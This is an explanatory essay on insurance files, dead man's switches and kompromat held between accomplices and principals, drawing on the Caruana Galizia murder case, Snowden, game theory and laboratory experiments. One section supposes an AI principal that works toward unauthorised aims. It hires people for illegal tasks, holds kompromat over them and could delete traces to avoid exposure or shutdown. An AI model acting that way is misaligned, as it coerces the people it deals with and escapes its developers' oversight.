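# Insurance files and dead man's switches: evidence that accomplices keep against the people they work for

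## What an insurance file is and how it is meant to protect its holder

An insurance file is evidence that someone keeps against a more powerful party, arranged so that harming the keeper leads to its release. Melvin Theuma, a Maltese taxi driver, started one in 2018. Fearing for his life, he secretly recorded his conversations with Yorgen Fenech, the businessman who, by Theuma's account, had hired him to arrange the murder of the journalist Daphne Caruana Galizia (Bouvart and Michel, *The Unswept Corners of Daphne's Murder*, 2020). Fenech denied any involvement, and a jury acquitted him in September 2026 (ABC News, *Jury in Malta acquits businessman in killing of investigative journalist*, 2026).

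The principal is the person, organisation or AI system that gives the orders and pays for the work. An intermediary is a person hired to carry out those orders or pass them to others, as Theuma admits he was. Kompromat, from the Russian for "compromising material", is material held over someone to control what they do. In *Kompromat Can Align Incentives But Ruin Reputations*, the political scientists Hübert and Little (2021) treat it as a tool that leaders use on their subordinates. Their recurring example is Stalin, who kept damaging facts about the men he put in charge of the secret police, ranging from drinking to the murder of a superior. An insurance file is instead held by a subordinate against the boss. The same tape could serve as either, but kompromat is usually used to make someone act, while the owner of an insurance file mostly wants someone not to act.

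A dead man's switch is an arrangement that acts when its owner stops giving a signal. The idea comes from transport. A steam locomotive carried a fireman who could almost always stop the train if the driver fainted, but the driver of an electric tram or underground train often worked alone. Engineers therefore built control handles that cut the power and apply the brakes when the driver lets go. Lawn mowers work on the same principle. The blades of every walk-behind mower sold in the United States since 1982 must stop within three seconds of the user letting go.

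These machines go into a safe state when the operator lets go. Engineers call the reverse design fail-deadly, as in a bomb that explodes when the person holding the trigger lets go. An insurance file with a dead man's switch is also fail-deadly, since the owner's silence sets off the damage. With a software switch, the owner logs in every week or replies to an automatic email instead of gripping a handle. Many insurance files need no such device, because the owner can leave a sealed envelope with someone, such as a sister, and tell her when to open it.

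### Why accomplices need one

Unlike an employee who fears a lawful employer, an accomplice can't go to the police without confessing to a crime. Gambetta and Przepiorka (2019), in *Sharing Compromising Information as a Cooperative Strategy*, study people in this position, who have reason to distrust one another and cannot, or would rather not, rely on the law. Such people sometimes hand over evidence against themselves to gain trust. The two sociologists trace this idea to an example from the economist Thomas Schelling, in which a kidnap victim confesses a crime to his captor so that the captor can safely let him go. The maker of an insurance file gets no such cooperation and generally has to collect evidence against the other side in secret.

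An accomplice is in danger because of what he knows. Once he has done the work, the principal has little further use for him and good reason to fear him. Theuma told a Maltese court that he thought Fenech and Keith Schembri, then the prime minister's chief of staff, might hire killers to stop him talking, and that Fenech had assured him he would come to no harm, according to MaltaToday's *Melvin Theuma claims he feared Yorgen Fenech and Keith Schembri*. Schembri has also denied any part in the murder. Whether or not this testimony is true, it illustrates the accomplice's problem, which is that a principal can easily promise not to harm him and no court will enforce the promise.

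Theuma also feared that he would take the blame. The three men accused of planting the bomb did not know about Fenech, so the trail would have ended with Theuma, the middleman. MaltaToday's *Melvin Theuma testifies in Daphne Caruana Galizia murder compilation* describes his recordings as an insurance policy "of sorts" against this. In The Shift News' *I feared losing everything* (2026), a former business partner of Fenech's recalls Theuma repeating, "They will get rid of me and then blame me for everything."

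A recording has to do rather different things to protect against these two fears. Against blame, it is ordinary defence evidence that only has to reach a court, and its owner need not threaten anybody with it. Protecting against murder is much harder, because the recording has to work without its owner and has to influence the principal beforehand.

### The five working parts

To deter a killing, an insurance file needs evidence, copies in safe hands, a trigger for releasing them, an audience that would punish the principal, and a warning to the principal that the file exists.

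The evidence has to show something the principal badly wants to hide and connect him to it. Otherwise the holder has only his word, which is easy to doubt because he is a confessed accomplice with a motive to shift the blame. The misdeed also has to stay secret. Gambetta and Przepiorka note that compromising information loses its binding force if the police, a reporter or a hacker discovers the misdeed independently.

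If there is only one copy, the principal can steal it and then do as he likes. The owner therefore needs custodians, who are people or services that hold a copy, or part of the key to it, on the owner's behalf. The security expert Schneier (2013) reports in *Snowden's Dead Man's Switch* that Edward Snowden, who leaked documents from the US National Security Agency in 2013, gave encrypted copies to various people and set up an automatic system to send out the key if something happened to him. A custodian who has an encrypted file without the key cannot read it or sell its contents. The publisher WikiLeaks had gone further in 2010 by putting a 1.4-gigabyte encrypted "insurance file" on a public web page. Anyone could take a copy, and only the passphrase had to stay secret.

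However, each custodian also adds risk, because he may lose his nerve, change sides or attract police attention. In *How to Organize Crime*, the economists Baccara and Bar-Isaac (2008) analyse a similar trade-off inside criminal groups, where spreading information widely can build trust among members but leaves the whole group more exposed to law enforcement.

The trigger is the event that causes release, such as a death, an arrest or a missed check-in. If nobody has settled what it is, the copies may survive their owner but never be released. A trigger can also fail. In 2003 a train driver at Waterfall, south of Sydney, had a heart attack at the controls, and the weight of his slumped body kept the safety pedal pressed down; the train derailed and seven people died. An insurance file could fail in a similar way if captors force the holder to keep checking in, or if he disappears and his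 custodians are unsure whether to act.

Deterrence depends on the file coming out if the holder is harmed and staying hidden otherwise, so a trigger that goes off too easily also weakens it. If the holder falls ill and misses a login, the file ruins the principal even though he did nothing. A principal who expects this has less reason to behave well. Hübert and Little make a similar point about kompromat: a subordinate is less willing to take the job if the material may come out by accident or because the leader wrongly thinks he has lied.

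Schneier also objects that, under Snowden's arrangement, somebody who wanted the documents published could kill him to trigger their release. Readers of his blog replied that this gave the US government a reason to protect Snowden from everyone else. Both effects seem real. Which is larger depends on who else wants the material published and how far they would go, and the holder may have no way of knowing either.

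An insurance file's protection also depends on its audience. Gambetta and Przepiorka write that the main condition for compromising information to bind anyone is a belief that the enforcers, once informed, will very probably punish. They add that the ideal enforcer acts promptly when told of an offence but does not go looking for offences, because a more active police force might find the secret on its own. The protection can fail if the audience is corrupt. One of Theuma's friends testified that he did not trust the police with the recordings and feared they would seize and destroy them, according to The Shift News' *Melvin Theuma's mentor testifies about disgraced commissioner's botched intervention* (2026). The protection can also fail if the audience has grown used to scandal. Hübert and Little cite research on Russian election campaigns of the 1990s, in which candidates used compromising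 material so freely that voters eventually disregarded all but the most scandalous revelations.

An insurance file can deter the principal only if he knows about it. If he doesn't, he may have the holder killed, and the file's release then brings only revenge. But warning him is dangerous, because he learns that his own man has been collecting evidence against him and may start hunting for the copies. The warning can also look like a bluff, since the holder can hardly prove that the copies are safe without giving away where they are. WikiLeaks handled part of this by openly using the word "insurance" while leaving outsiders to guess at the contents. Another leak site, Cryptome, speculated that volunteers would send out the passphrase if the US authorities took WikiLeaks down or something happened to its founder, Julian Assange, according to the Irish Examiner's *Mysterious ‘insurance file’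 posted on WikiLeaks’ ‘Afghan War Diary’*.

For the file to matter after the holder is harmed, a copy has to survive, the trigger has to work and the audience has to believe what it receives. If each of these has, hypothetically, an 80% chance, and they are independent, the chance of all three is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%. An arrangement can therefore be fairly reliable in every part and still fail about half the time. The quality of the evidence determines how much the principal would lose, and the warning determines whether he takes any of this into account before he acts.

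### Protection, extortion and bargaining with prosecutors

The same recording can support three different demands, though people tend to describe them all as "having something on" someone.

A holder who wants protection asks to be left unharmed. The principal can easily meet this demand by doing nothing, and if all goes well, nobody ever opens the file.

Extortion means asking for money or favours in return for silence. It is a crime in its own right in most countries, but the greater danger to the holder is that it weakens the protection the file was supposed to give. Because a recording is easy to copy, the principal can never be certain that a payment has bought back every copy, and has to expect further demands. A principal who would have tolerated a silent accomplice may decide not to tolerate one who keeps asking for more.

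A holder who turns informer offers prosecutors the evidence in exchange for leniency or a pardon. Once the authorities have it, the threat to release it no longer deters anyone, and the holder has to rely on the state to keep him safe. Theuma ended up in this position. He told the jury in Fenech's trial that the government had promised him a pardon if he told the whole truth, and his immunity also depended on disclosing what he knew about other major crimes, according to The Malta Independent's *Even after she died, he still wanted to kill her* (2026).

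A holder can drift from one of these uses to another without intending to. Fenech's former business partner testified that Theuma grew anxious whenever Fenech did not answer his calls, and that he sometimes threatened to go to the police or to the prime minister's office and expose everything. He once sent a photograph of himself near police headquarters. That account includes no demand for money, but a man who threatens exposure because his calls go unanswered is already using the threat for more than protecting his life, and he could easily go on to ask for help with a lawyer's bill. As the police close in, however, the holder gains less from keeping quiet and more from talking to them, particularly if another accomplice might talk first.

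The principal can foresee that a holder he spares today might trade the same tape for a pardon next year, which weakens the file's protection from the start. The file makes killing the holder riskier, but leaving him alive is still not safe.

### When the principal is an AI

An AI system could be on either side of such an arrangement. An AI principal (an AI system that instructs and pays people in pursuit of aims its developers and operators did not authorise) might hire someone online to open accounts, collect parcels or pass on messages. By the end of the job, it may hold that person's name and address, proof of payment and a written record of him agreeing to do something illegal. This material is kompromat, because the AI could threaten to send it all to the police if he quits. The hired person may also have kept a file of his own, containing the AI's messages, the payment records and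 perhaps recordings of its voice.

The worker's file might deter the AI from using its kompromat. Release of the worker's records could lead the AI's developer to shut it down, for instance, and the AI would hold back if such harm outweighed what it stood to gain from its threat. This is protection in the sense above, and it needs all five parts, including a warning that the AI receives and takes into account.

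Or the file might expose the AI by showing the authorities or the developer what it is doing. This requires good evidence, a surviving copy and an audience that will believe it. The holder doesn't have to warn the AI first, and doing so could well give it time to delete its traces or move elsewhere.

The two aims conflict more than they might seem to. A worker neutralises the threat against himself by keeping his records secret, which leaves the AI running and still in control of everyone else it has hired. If he exposes the AI, he gives up his hold over it and probably reveals his own offences, so much depends on what the authorities offer him. Evidence on whether either aim can be achieved comes from formal theory, laboratory experiments, the record of encrypted release systems, and court cases in which accomplices or political insiders kept such files. Research on how investigators test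 recordings, along with tests of AI models and real incidents involving them, bears on whether any of this evidence applies when the principal is not human.

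## Theory: when the threat of release deters harm

Schelling's *An Essay on Bargaining* (1980), a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict* (first published in 1960), describes a kidnapper who would like to free his prisoner, but the prisoner has no reason to keep a promise of silence once he is free. If the prisoner confesses to a crime, or commits one in front of the kidnapper, the promise becomes believable because the kidnapper then has evidence to use against him if he talks. Schelling compares this to a company's legal "right" to be sued. A company that no one could sue would struggle to borrow money, because lenders could not enforce its promise to repay.

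An accomplice has the same problem with the roles reversed, because he can't trust the stronger party, the principal, to keep a promise not to harm him. A principal who meant to keep that promise might gain by giving the accomplice a signed confession, because an accomplice who feels safe has less reason to go to the police. Hardly any principal would do this, because the accomplice could also trade the confession for a pardon, so the accomplice has to rely on a threat.

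### Why automatic release makes the threat believable

A blackmailer's threat is weak because he usually gains nothing by publishing if the victim refuses to pay. He would lose the only thing he had to sell, and he might go to prison. Schelling points out that the blackmailer would still like to bind himself to carry out the threat, because if it works he never has to act on it.

Ellsberg's *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (1968), the text of a 1959 lecture, treats this implausibility as a general feature of threats and lists some ways to overcome it. The threatener can bind himself irrevocably, or stake something that he loses if he backs down. He can also leave the victim unsure what a rational person would do, or seem irrational himself.

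*Threats Without Binding Commitment* (Shavell and Spier, 2002) analyzes a blackmailer who cannot commit to carrying out his threat or to dropping it if he is paid. If carrying it out would leave him worse off, he gets no money. If he would benefit from carrying it out, the victim cannot be sure that paying will stop him. In that case, when the game has a fixed number of rounds, the victim pays nothing and the blackmailer carries out the threat. A payment in the last round would not stop him from publishing, so the victim has no reason to make one, and the same reasoning then applies to each earlier round.

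A living accomplice who released the evidence would probably go to prison too, so the principal can doubt that he would do it over an unpaid fee. Once he has been murdered, he no longer has prison to fear, but somebody else has to release the evidence. If he left it with his sister, releasing it can no longer save him and may put her in danger, while the principal would pay a good deal to stop her. Schelling notes that once a threat has failed to deter, both sides have an interest in undoing it. A principal who foresees that he could make a deal with the sister may not be much deterred by the evidence she holds.

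The remedy is to take the decision away from everyone. Schelling gives the example of a man who visibly carries explosives that will destroy both him and any attacker. He deters assault better if he has no control over the explosives. Some trucks carry signs warning that the driver cannot control the alarm and locks, and banks use time locks on vaults for the same reason, since there is little point in threatening a man who can't open the door. A dead man's switch takes away the decision to release a file, so the principal has nobody to bribe or frighten when release is due.

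Schelling also suggests leaving the threat to an agent whose pay or reputation depends on carrying it out and who suffers none of the other consequences. A journalist comes fairly close, because she gains from publishing. But she may prefer to publish while the holder is still alive, and any custodian eager enough to make the threat credible is hard to restrain until the holder dies.

The wording of the instructions matters too. Schelling advises leaving as little room as possible for judgement and tying the threat to visible acts, not intentions. If the instruction is "Release this if I am murdered", the custodian may have to decide whether a car crash was murder. "Release this if I die" leaves much less to judgement, but it also punishes the principal if the holder dies by accident. And if the holder is seriously ill, the principal expects the file to come out soon anyway, so he has less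 to lose by killing the holder.

A file released only on the holder's death does not deter smaller harms. Schelling observes that a threatened party can proceed in steps, each too small to trigger the response. A principal might stop paying, then have the holder followed, then frighten one of the custodians. The holder could respond by dividing the material and releasing a little for each step. Schelling likes this method because carrying out the first small threats makes the later ones believable. But it is risky for an accomplice, since every release also gives the police a lead.

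### The principal's calculation

Even a threat that the principal fully believes may not deter him, because he will weigh the harm from a release against the danger of leaving the holder alive. Simple arithmetic, which is not a published model, can illustrate that comparison.

Let D be the principal's loss if the evidence comes out and people believe it. Let r, the release probability, be the chance that the file comes out if he has the holder killed or silences him in some other way. Silencing the holder also brings other losses k, such as the killer's fee and the risk of a murder charge. The principal's expected loss from silencing the holder is therefore k + rD.

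Leaving the holder alive has a price as well. There is a chance t that a living holder informs anyway, which costs tD on average, and the holder may extract payments m. The total is tD + m. The file therefore protects its owner only if

k + rD > tD + m.

In the base case, D = 100, k = 10, r = 0.5, t = 0.3 and m = 0. The value of r is close to the 51% in the earlier three-step example. Killing the holder brings an expected loss of 10 + 50 = 60 and leaving him alone brings one of 30, so he is safe. The table changes one number at a time.

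| Change | Cost of killing him | Cost of leaving him alive | Safe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 + 50 = 60 | 30 + 0 = 30 | Yes |
| t rises to 0.7 | 10 + 50 = 60 | 70 + 0 = 70 | No |
| r falls to 0.1 | 10 + 10 = 20 | 30 + 0 = 30 | No |
| m rises to 40 | 10 + 50 = 60 | 30 + 40 = 70 | No |

Prosecutors who offer leniency raise t, a burglar who finds most of the copies lowers r, and a greedy holder raises m. Any one of these changes can end the holder's protection, even though the recording is as damaging as before. With the other numbers at their starting values, the holder stops being safe when t rises to 0.6, r falls to 0.2, or m rises to 30.

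He fully controls only m. He would like to lower t by promising never to inform, but like Schelling's prisoner, he has no obvious way to commit himself to that promise.

Rewriting the inequality as (r − t)D > m − k shows that better evidence helps the holder only if the file is more likely to come out after his death than he is to inform while alive. If r is 0.1 and t is 0.3, stronger evidence puts him in more danger. At those values, with k = 10 and no payments, he is safe when D is below 50 and in danger when it is above 50.

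A badly kept file can endanger an accomplice who was safe without one. Suppose he has recorded nothing, and his word alone would do the principal only 20 in damage. With t at 0.3, the principal expects to lose 6 by leaving him alive and 10 by killing him, so the principal lets him live. Now suppose the accomplice makes a tape that raises D to 100 but leaves the copies where the principal can probably find them, so r is 0.1. Once the principal learns of the tape, he expects to lose 30 by leaving the accomplice alive and 20 by killing him.

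These sums leave out several things. The principal acts on his own estimate of r, which may be wrong. D may also differ between the two sides of the inequality. A tape usually does more damage with a living witness to explain it, which gives the principal more reason to kill, but a murder tends to make the dead man's recordings more believable. t also grows with time. If the holder has a 10% chance of informing in any given year, he has a 65% chance of doing so within ten years, which is past the 0.6 at which the file stops protecting him in this example. A principal who plans that far ahead might kill a holder whom a more short-sighted one would leave alone.

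### The dilemma of disclosure

If the file is secret, the principal acts as though r were zero. He expects to lose 10 by killing the holder and 30 by leaving him alive, so he has the holder killed. If the holder announces the file, the expected loss from killing him rises to 60, unless the principal can find the copies. Suppose a search would reduce r from 0.5 to 0.1. The expected loss from killing the holder would then be 20 plus the cost of the search, which is less than 30 if the search costs less than 10. A holder who announces a file therefore needs copies that are hard to find as well as numerous. Three copies in three relatives' houses may be no better than one if the principal's men can visit all the relatives in an afternoon.

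Announcing the file also changes what the principal thinks of the holder. If the principal had trusted him and put t at only 0.05, the expected loss from leaving him alive would have been 5, and the principal would have had no reason to kill him. On learning that the holder has been recording him for months, the principal may well raise t to 0.3, and from then on the holder's life depends on the file working. Announcing the file therefore makes sense mainly for a holder who is already in danger, though he often can't tell how much danger he is in.

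According to Schelling, the best defence against a threat is to do what it would deter before the other side can make it. An accomplice is therefore most exposed between his first recording and his warning, especially if the principal hears of the recordings from someone else. The copies have to be out of the house before he gives the warning. The warning must also reach everyone who might order him killed. A partner of the principal's who has never heard of the file, or who does not appear in it, has no reason to hold back.

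Playing the principal a short extract shows him that the evidence exists, but not that anyone else has a copy. It may also reveal when and where the holder made the recording, and so help him guess who else knows about it.

An accomplice can also bluff, and how well this works depends on what other accomplices do. Suppose the principal thinks that a certain share of accomplices keep a file that has a 50% chance of coming out. If he can't tell which ones do, he will put r for each of them at half that share. With the other starting numbers unchanged, r has to exceed 0.2 to deter him, so he leaves all of them alone if he believes that more than 40% keep files. The files then also protect accomplices who don't keep one. This protection is insecure, because a principal who finds out that one accomplice was bluffing will lower his estimate for the rest.

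### People who would gain from the release

People other than the principal might also kill the holder. Schneier objected to Edward Snowden's arrangement because somebody might kill Snowden to get the documents released, and the same objection applies to accomplices. A businessman's accomplice who keeps a tape might have to fear the businessman's rivals, or a political opponent of the people on the tape.

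A higher probability of release, r, does more to deter the principal from killing the holder, but it also gives a rival more reason to kill him. A rival who would gain 60 from publication can expect 30 from killing the holder if r is 0.5, and 54 if r is 0.9. In this respect, a dead man's switch that releases the file whoever kills the holder is worse than a sister who would want to know who killed him before she released it.

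The danger from a rival is probably usually smaller than the danger from the principal himself. Some of Schneier's readers pointed out that a rival would need a fairly good idea of what was in the documents to be sure that they did not damage him too. A rival with the means to kill the holder could also probably get the material from him without killing him. In an ordinary criminal case, few outsiders are likely to know that a file exists unless the holder has talked about it.

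The principal's reason to protect the holder from rivals also depends on r. If the file would be released half the time when a rival killed the holder, the principal's expected loss from the killing would be 50, and he might spend something to prevent it. Another of Schneier's readers concluded, less reassuringly, that the US government now had more reason to capture Snowden before anyone else reached him. A principal could similarly invite an accomplice to stay at his country house, both to protect him from rivals and to question him about the copies.

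### Who should hold the evidence

Who holds the evidence matters a great deal, because his arrest or weakness can bring it out. Baccara and Bar-Isaac study this question for a whole criminal group. Each member has some evidence about himself, such as his whereabouts or proof of a crime, and can reveal it to another member. The recipient can use it to punish him, which helps keep him cooperative. But if the police catch the recipient, they also catch everyone whose evidence he has.

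A 2006 version of their paper works through an example with four members. The group gains 1 for each member who gives someone a hold over him and loses 2 for each member the police catch. The police have a 25% chance of catching A and the same chance of catching B. If A gives his evidence to B, the group suffers an extra loss only when the police catch B and would otherwise have missed A. That loss averages 2 × 0.25 × 0.75, or 0.375, which is less than the gain of 1, so the arrangement is worthwhile. The same is true if B gives his evidence to A.

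The best choice for C and D depends on how likely the police are to catch them. If the police also have a 25% chance of catching each of them, they should exchange evidence with each other, for an expected loss of 0.375 each. Giving it to A or B would raise that loss to about 0.66, because the arrest of either A or B would expose them. But if the police have a 50% chance of catching each of them, the expected loss is 0.5 each if they exchange evidence and only 0.44 if they give it to A or B. The best arrangement switches from separate pairs to a central hub when the chance of catching each of them passes 7/16, or about 44%.

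The general model gives the same pattern. If members run similar risks, the group should exchange evidence in pairs or not at all. If their risks differ widely, the evidence should go to the people the police are least likely to catch. If the police find criminals through their crimes, the ideal hub may be someone who takes no part in any crime.

An insurance file usually violates this advice, because the accomplice who keeps the evidence also arranged the job or carried it out, so he is one of the people the police are most likely to arrest. If detectives find the tape when they search his home, the principal suffers as much as if the accomplice had gone to them voluntarily. The chance of such a search therefore belongs in t, and a loyal but careless holder may have a higher t than a disloyal one who covers his tracks. Both the principal and the accomplice are safer if someone outside the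 criminal business holds the only copies.

Baccara and Bar-Isaac also suggest that the punishment in their model could be an anonymous tip to the authorities. Longer prison sentences could then make sharing evidence so dangerous that the group gives it up. If they fall short of that, they strengthen the hold that members have over one another and help the group stay together. With an insurance file, a heavier sentence for the principal similarly raises D, which protects the holder if r is greater than t and endangers him if r is smaller.

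### Evidence as a hostage, and the effect of leniency

Leniency only hurt the holder in the principal's calculation, but Buccirossi and Spagnolo (2005), in *Leniency Policies and Illegal Transactions*, show that it can also give his threat some force. They model a businessman who bribes an official for an illegal favour. The businessman pays first, and the official can then keep the money and do nothing, since no court will enforce the deal. To prevent this, the two can create hard evidence of their agreement, which either could take to the authorities. Buccirossi and Spagnolo call this evidence a "hostage".

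Suppose, for illustration, that the fine for bribery is 100 and the authorities have a 20% chance of finding the evidence in an audit. A businessman whom the official has cheated loses 20 on average if he stays silent and 100 if he reports the crime, so he won't report it. The official can therefore take the bribe and do nothing, and the businessman, knowing this, never pays. Now suppose that, to break up criminal partnerships, the law reduces the fine to 10 for anyone who comes forward. A cheated businessman would now report the crime, because he would lose 10 instead of an average of 20. The official therefore delivers the favour, which makes the businessman willing to pay the bribe.

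The businessman must also be willing to keep quiet when the official behaves. If the favour is worth 200 to him, he can expect 0.8 × 200 − 20 = 140 from silence, whereas reporting would cost him the whole profit and a fine of 10. Only a reward of more than 140 would tempt him. Buccirossi and Spagnolo conclude that a leniency policy can avoid this side effect either by keeping the fine for those who report at least as high as the fine they could expect if they kept quiet, or by paying at least one party more than he could hope to gain from the crime.

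Their result corrects the simple inequality, in which t is the same whatever the principal does. A holder is much better off if he would inform after a betrayal and stay silent otherwise, and moderate leniency can put him in that position. But the businessman stays silent because he has a profit to lose. An accomplice to a murder has often already spent his money and expects nothing more from the principal, so a reduced sentence may tempt him however well the principal treats him. The model fits a continuing arrangement, such as regular payments or a job in the principal's firm, better than a single killing.

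Buccirossi and Spagnolo note that a partner with a known taste for violent revenge needs no evidence to enforce a deal, and principals are more likely than their hired men to have that reputation. *Crime, Information and Leniency* (2017), another theoretical paper, finds that offering leniency to informants is feasible only if the organisation they desert is not too good at taking revenge. A feared principal therefore keeps t low without any help from the holder. This makes the holder safer in one respect but leaves him fewer ways out if the file fails.

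People in business cartels, a less violent setting, also keep evidence that could convict them. Aubert, Rey and Kovacic (2005), in *The Impact of Leniency and Whistleblowing Programs on Cartels*, ask why investigators so often find notes and memos that the companies had strong reasons to destroy. Investigators found hundreds of documents in the case of the "Lombard cartel" of Austrian banks, which the European Commission ruled against in 2002. Some of the documents mentioned the need to avoid or destroy traces of the cartel's meetings.

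Firms in a cartel keep evidence partly because price-fixing agreements cover many products and contingencies, and people need notes to remember them. But a firm may also keep evidence because it expects the cartel to end. In one version of the model, a firm knows that its partner is keeping evidence and has to decide whether to do the same. If the risk of an audit is 15% and the cartel has a 10% chance of collapsing in each period, immunity alone does not make keeping evidence worthwhile; the firm would need a reward equal to 35% of the fine. If the chance of collapse is 20%, immunity is enough. So the temptation to build a file for the authorities grows as the partnership nears its end, and an accomplice's partnership often ends once he has done the job.

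Firms can also keep evidence to discipline one another. A cartel member who might otherwise undercut the agreed price keeps to it if his partners can report him. In this version of the model, unlike the bribery case, the threat works without leniency, because a firm that expects its partner to report loses nothing further by reporting too. Leniency weakens the threat, since the cheat may reach the authorities first and pay less. Agisilaou (2013), a doctoral thesis on antitrust leniency, also models firms that deliberately keep incriminating evidence because it helps the cartel work.

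The motives of individual employees come closest to those behind an insurance file. Aubert and colleagues suggest that an employee who negotiates for the cartel may keep evidence to help him negotiate a pay rise, or to make sure that the owners pay a promised bonus. He may also want to protect himself from blame by showing that he was following orders. Melvin Theuma wanted his recordings to protect him from blame too. In their model, a firm that would like to replace informed employees with better ones may keep them, because it would have to pay off each one it let go, who could otherwise claim a reward for informing. The evidence protects a job, and the employer's alternative is to pay the employee off, not to kill him, so little can be inferred from the result about whether a file can protect a life. It does show that evidence can change an employer's behaviour even if nobody makes an explicit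 threat.

### When each side holds a file on the other

The principal often has kompromat on the accomplice as well. This can make the accomplice safer, because he is less likely to inform on the principal if doing so would expose his own crimes. Suppose this lowers t from 0.7 to 0.3. The principal now expects to lose 30 instead of 70 by leaving him alive, and still loses 60 by killing him, so the principal is better off leaving him alive. In Hübert and Little's model of leaders and subordinates, kompromat can similarly benefit both, because the leader can trust what the subordinate tells him.

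Gambetta and Przepiorka, who also tested the idea in a laboratory, distinguish such mutual holds from one-sided ones. A gang that makes recruits confess to a crime or commit one gains a hold over them and gives none in return. Skull and Bones, a student society at Yale, does the same by having novices disclose an embarrassing secret. With mutual holds, each side has something to lose. For example, the head of Ashley Madison, a dating site for married people, recommended choosing a lover who runs the same risk as oneself. Gambetta and Przepiorka add that trust based on mutual holds can work between people who will meet only once and have no reputation to protect.

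For the balance to last, each side must expect to lose more from the other's file than it would gain by betrayal. Each file must also remain a threat after its owner's death, or one side could avoid release by killing the other. Suppose that either man would lose 100 if the other's file were released, that he would gain 20 by betraying the other, and that betrayal has a 50% chance of triggering release. His average loss from release is then 50, which exceeds the gain, so both men are deterred. If one of them would lose only 30 from release, his average loss is 15, which is less than the gain, and only goodwill would keep him from betrayal. The balance is therefore steadier when the two men have similar crimes to hide than when they hold similar amounts of evidence.

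An arrest can quickly upset this deterrence. Suppose the police already have enough on the accomplice that he will lose 80 of his 100 whatever he does. The principal's file can now add at most 20 to his losses, or 10 on average. He still gains at least 20 by informing, and probably more, because he can now trade his evidence for a lighter sentence. The principal and anyone else in the group can work this out too. Where full immunity goes only to the first to come forward, as Aubert and colleagues describe for cartels in the United States, each has a further reason not to wait for the others.

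Automatic release makes matters worse. If each man's switch has a 5% chance of a false alarm in a given year, the chance that at least one goes off is nearly 10%. One switch can also set off the other. If one man is arrested, he misses his check-in, which releases his file on the second man. The police then arrest the second man, and his switch goes off too. A single threat was believable because nobody could call off the release, but with two switches, neither man can stop the exchange even if both want to.

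Exposure from outside works differently because it usually affects only one side at first. If a reporter uncovers the accomplice's old crime, the principal's file on him becomes worthless, while the accomplice's file on the principal is as dangerous as ever. Nalepa and Sonin, in *How Does Kompromat Affect Politics?*, describe a political version in which a government can make it impossible to blackmail a compromised opponent by opening the records and forcing him out. Exposure frees the accomplice from blackmail but also puts him in danger. He no longer has a secret to protect by staying silent, so t goes back up to 0.7, and the principal again faces a cost of 70 for leaving him alive against 60 for having him killed.

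## Laboratory experiments on sharing compromising evidence

The theory assumes that people who fear exposure will treat a partner better, and that partners who are treated badly will expose them, even at a loss to themselves. Economists and sociologists have tested both assumptions in experiments where students play for small sums of money. None of these experiments included an actual insurance file. The closest was by Gambetta and Przepiorka, who had 186 students at the University of Bologna play a game that resembles planning a robbery.

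### The venture game

Two players independently decide whether to trust each other or stay out. If either stays out, both get €4.50. If both trust, a coin toss decides who guards the loot. The guard can share it, which gives each of them €6.50, or run off with it, which gives him €8.50 and costs his partner €1. Someone who expects every guard to run off should stay out, because trusting would bring him either €8.50 or a loss of €1, an average of €3.75. Two players who could rely on each other to share would each earn €2 more than by staying out.

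The students first played eight rounds, with a random partner each time. The computer then labelled the 94 students who had chosen to run off in three or more rounds "hawks" and the other 92 "doves". The students had not known they would be labelled, so the hawks had built up a bad record without realising it. This record served as the compromising information.

The students then played two more parts of nine rounds each. In one part the computer showed each player's label to his partner, and in the other the players chose whether to show it. Some students played both parts with penalties and the rest played both without, making four conditions. Where penalties existed, a player could pay €0.50 at the end of the round to take €4 from his partner, but only if both had chosen to trust and he had seen that his partner was a hawk. A hawk who revealed his label therefore gave his partner a hold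 over him, as Schelling's prisoner does.

Running off earns the guard only €2 more than sharing, so a €4 penalty should deter him if he thinks his partner is more likely than not to impose it. But punishing costs the partner €0.50 and doesn't recover any of the loot, so a purely selfish player would never do it. Gambetta and Przepiorka calculate that cooperation between hawks pays only if more than half of them are vengeful enough to punish anyway.

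Two hawks who had seen each other's labels also had a third choice, "no unless my partner chooses yes". If both picked it, nothing happened. If one picked it and the other chose to punish, both lost €4. This option is the closest thing in these experiments to a dead man's switch, because retaliation is automatic: the player commits to it before he knows what his partner will do and cannot relent later.

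However, the retaliation is triggered only when the partner punishes, not when he steals, and a thief can choose it as well as an honest player. Suppose a thief chooses this option and takes the loot, and his victim, already down €1, pays €0.50 to punish him. The victim then loses another €4 and ends the round at minus €5.50, while the thief keeps €4. A victim who foresees this has a good reason not to punish the thief. An insurance file could likewise protect an accomplice who had cheated his principal. Every condition with penalties also included automatic retaliation, so how much it added to the threat of a penalty alone is unknown.

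### What the hawks did

The regression coefficients in the supplement to Gambetta and Przepiorka's paper let readers calculate how often players trusted and then shared when both labels were known.

| How labels became known | Penalties? | Hawks with hawks | Doves with doves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatically | No | 23% | 63% |
| Automatically | Yes | 39% | 79% |
| By choice | No | 10% | 63% |
| By choice | Yes | 67% | 75% |

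Without penalties, hawks who knew they had met another hawk mostly tried to rob him. Penalties made them more cooperative, and among participants who had chosen to reveal their labels, the difference in cooperation between hawks and doves was no longer statistically significant. The labels alone did not make hawks more cooperative, which is evidence against another explanation Gambetta and Przepiorka considered, that hawks simply liked other hawks better.

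The 67% figure is uncertain because it is based on very few hawks. Gambetta and Przepiorka had predicted that hawks would reveal their labels more often when penalties were possible, since only hawks who could be penalized would be worth trusting. Instead, hawks revealed their labels less often, 44% of the time without penalties and 22% with them. Chance alone would produce a drop this large about four times in a thousand. Doves, who risked nothing, revealed their labels 84% of the time in both conditions.

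If each hawk revealed its label 22% of the time, both hawks in a pair would do so in only about one meeting in twenty. The coefficients and their standard errors suggest that the 67% cooperation rate is based on about twelve decisions: eight to cooperate, two to run off and two to stay out. With so few decisions, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 35% to 90%. The rise from 10% is too large to dismiss as luck, but the evidence that these hawks cooperated as much as doves is much weaker.

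Part of the rise from 10% to 67% is probably a selection effect rather than a result of the threat of penalties. A hawk who already meant to share the loot had less to fear from revealing his label than one who meant to steal it, so the few who came forward under the threat were probably the more cooperative ones. Without penalties, revealing carried no risk, and twice as many hawks did it.

Automatic disclosure avoided this problem because it revealed every hawk's record. It also resembles an insurance file more closely, since an accomplice who secretly records his principal doesn't ask for consent. Cooperation among hawks rose from 23% to 39%, but they still ran off with the loot in about a third of their decisions and remained far less reliable than doves. This rise is probably the better estimate of how much a hold can increase cooperation from an ordinary untrustworthy person.

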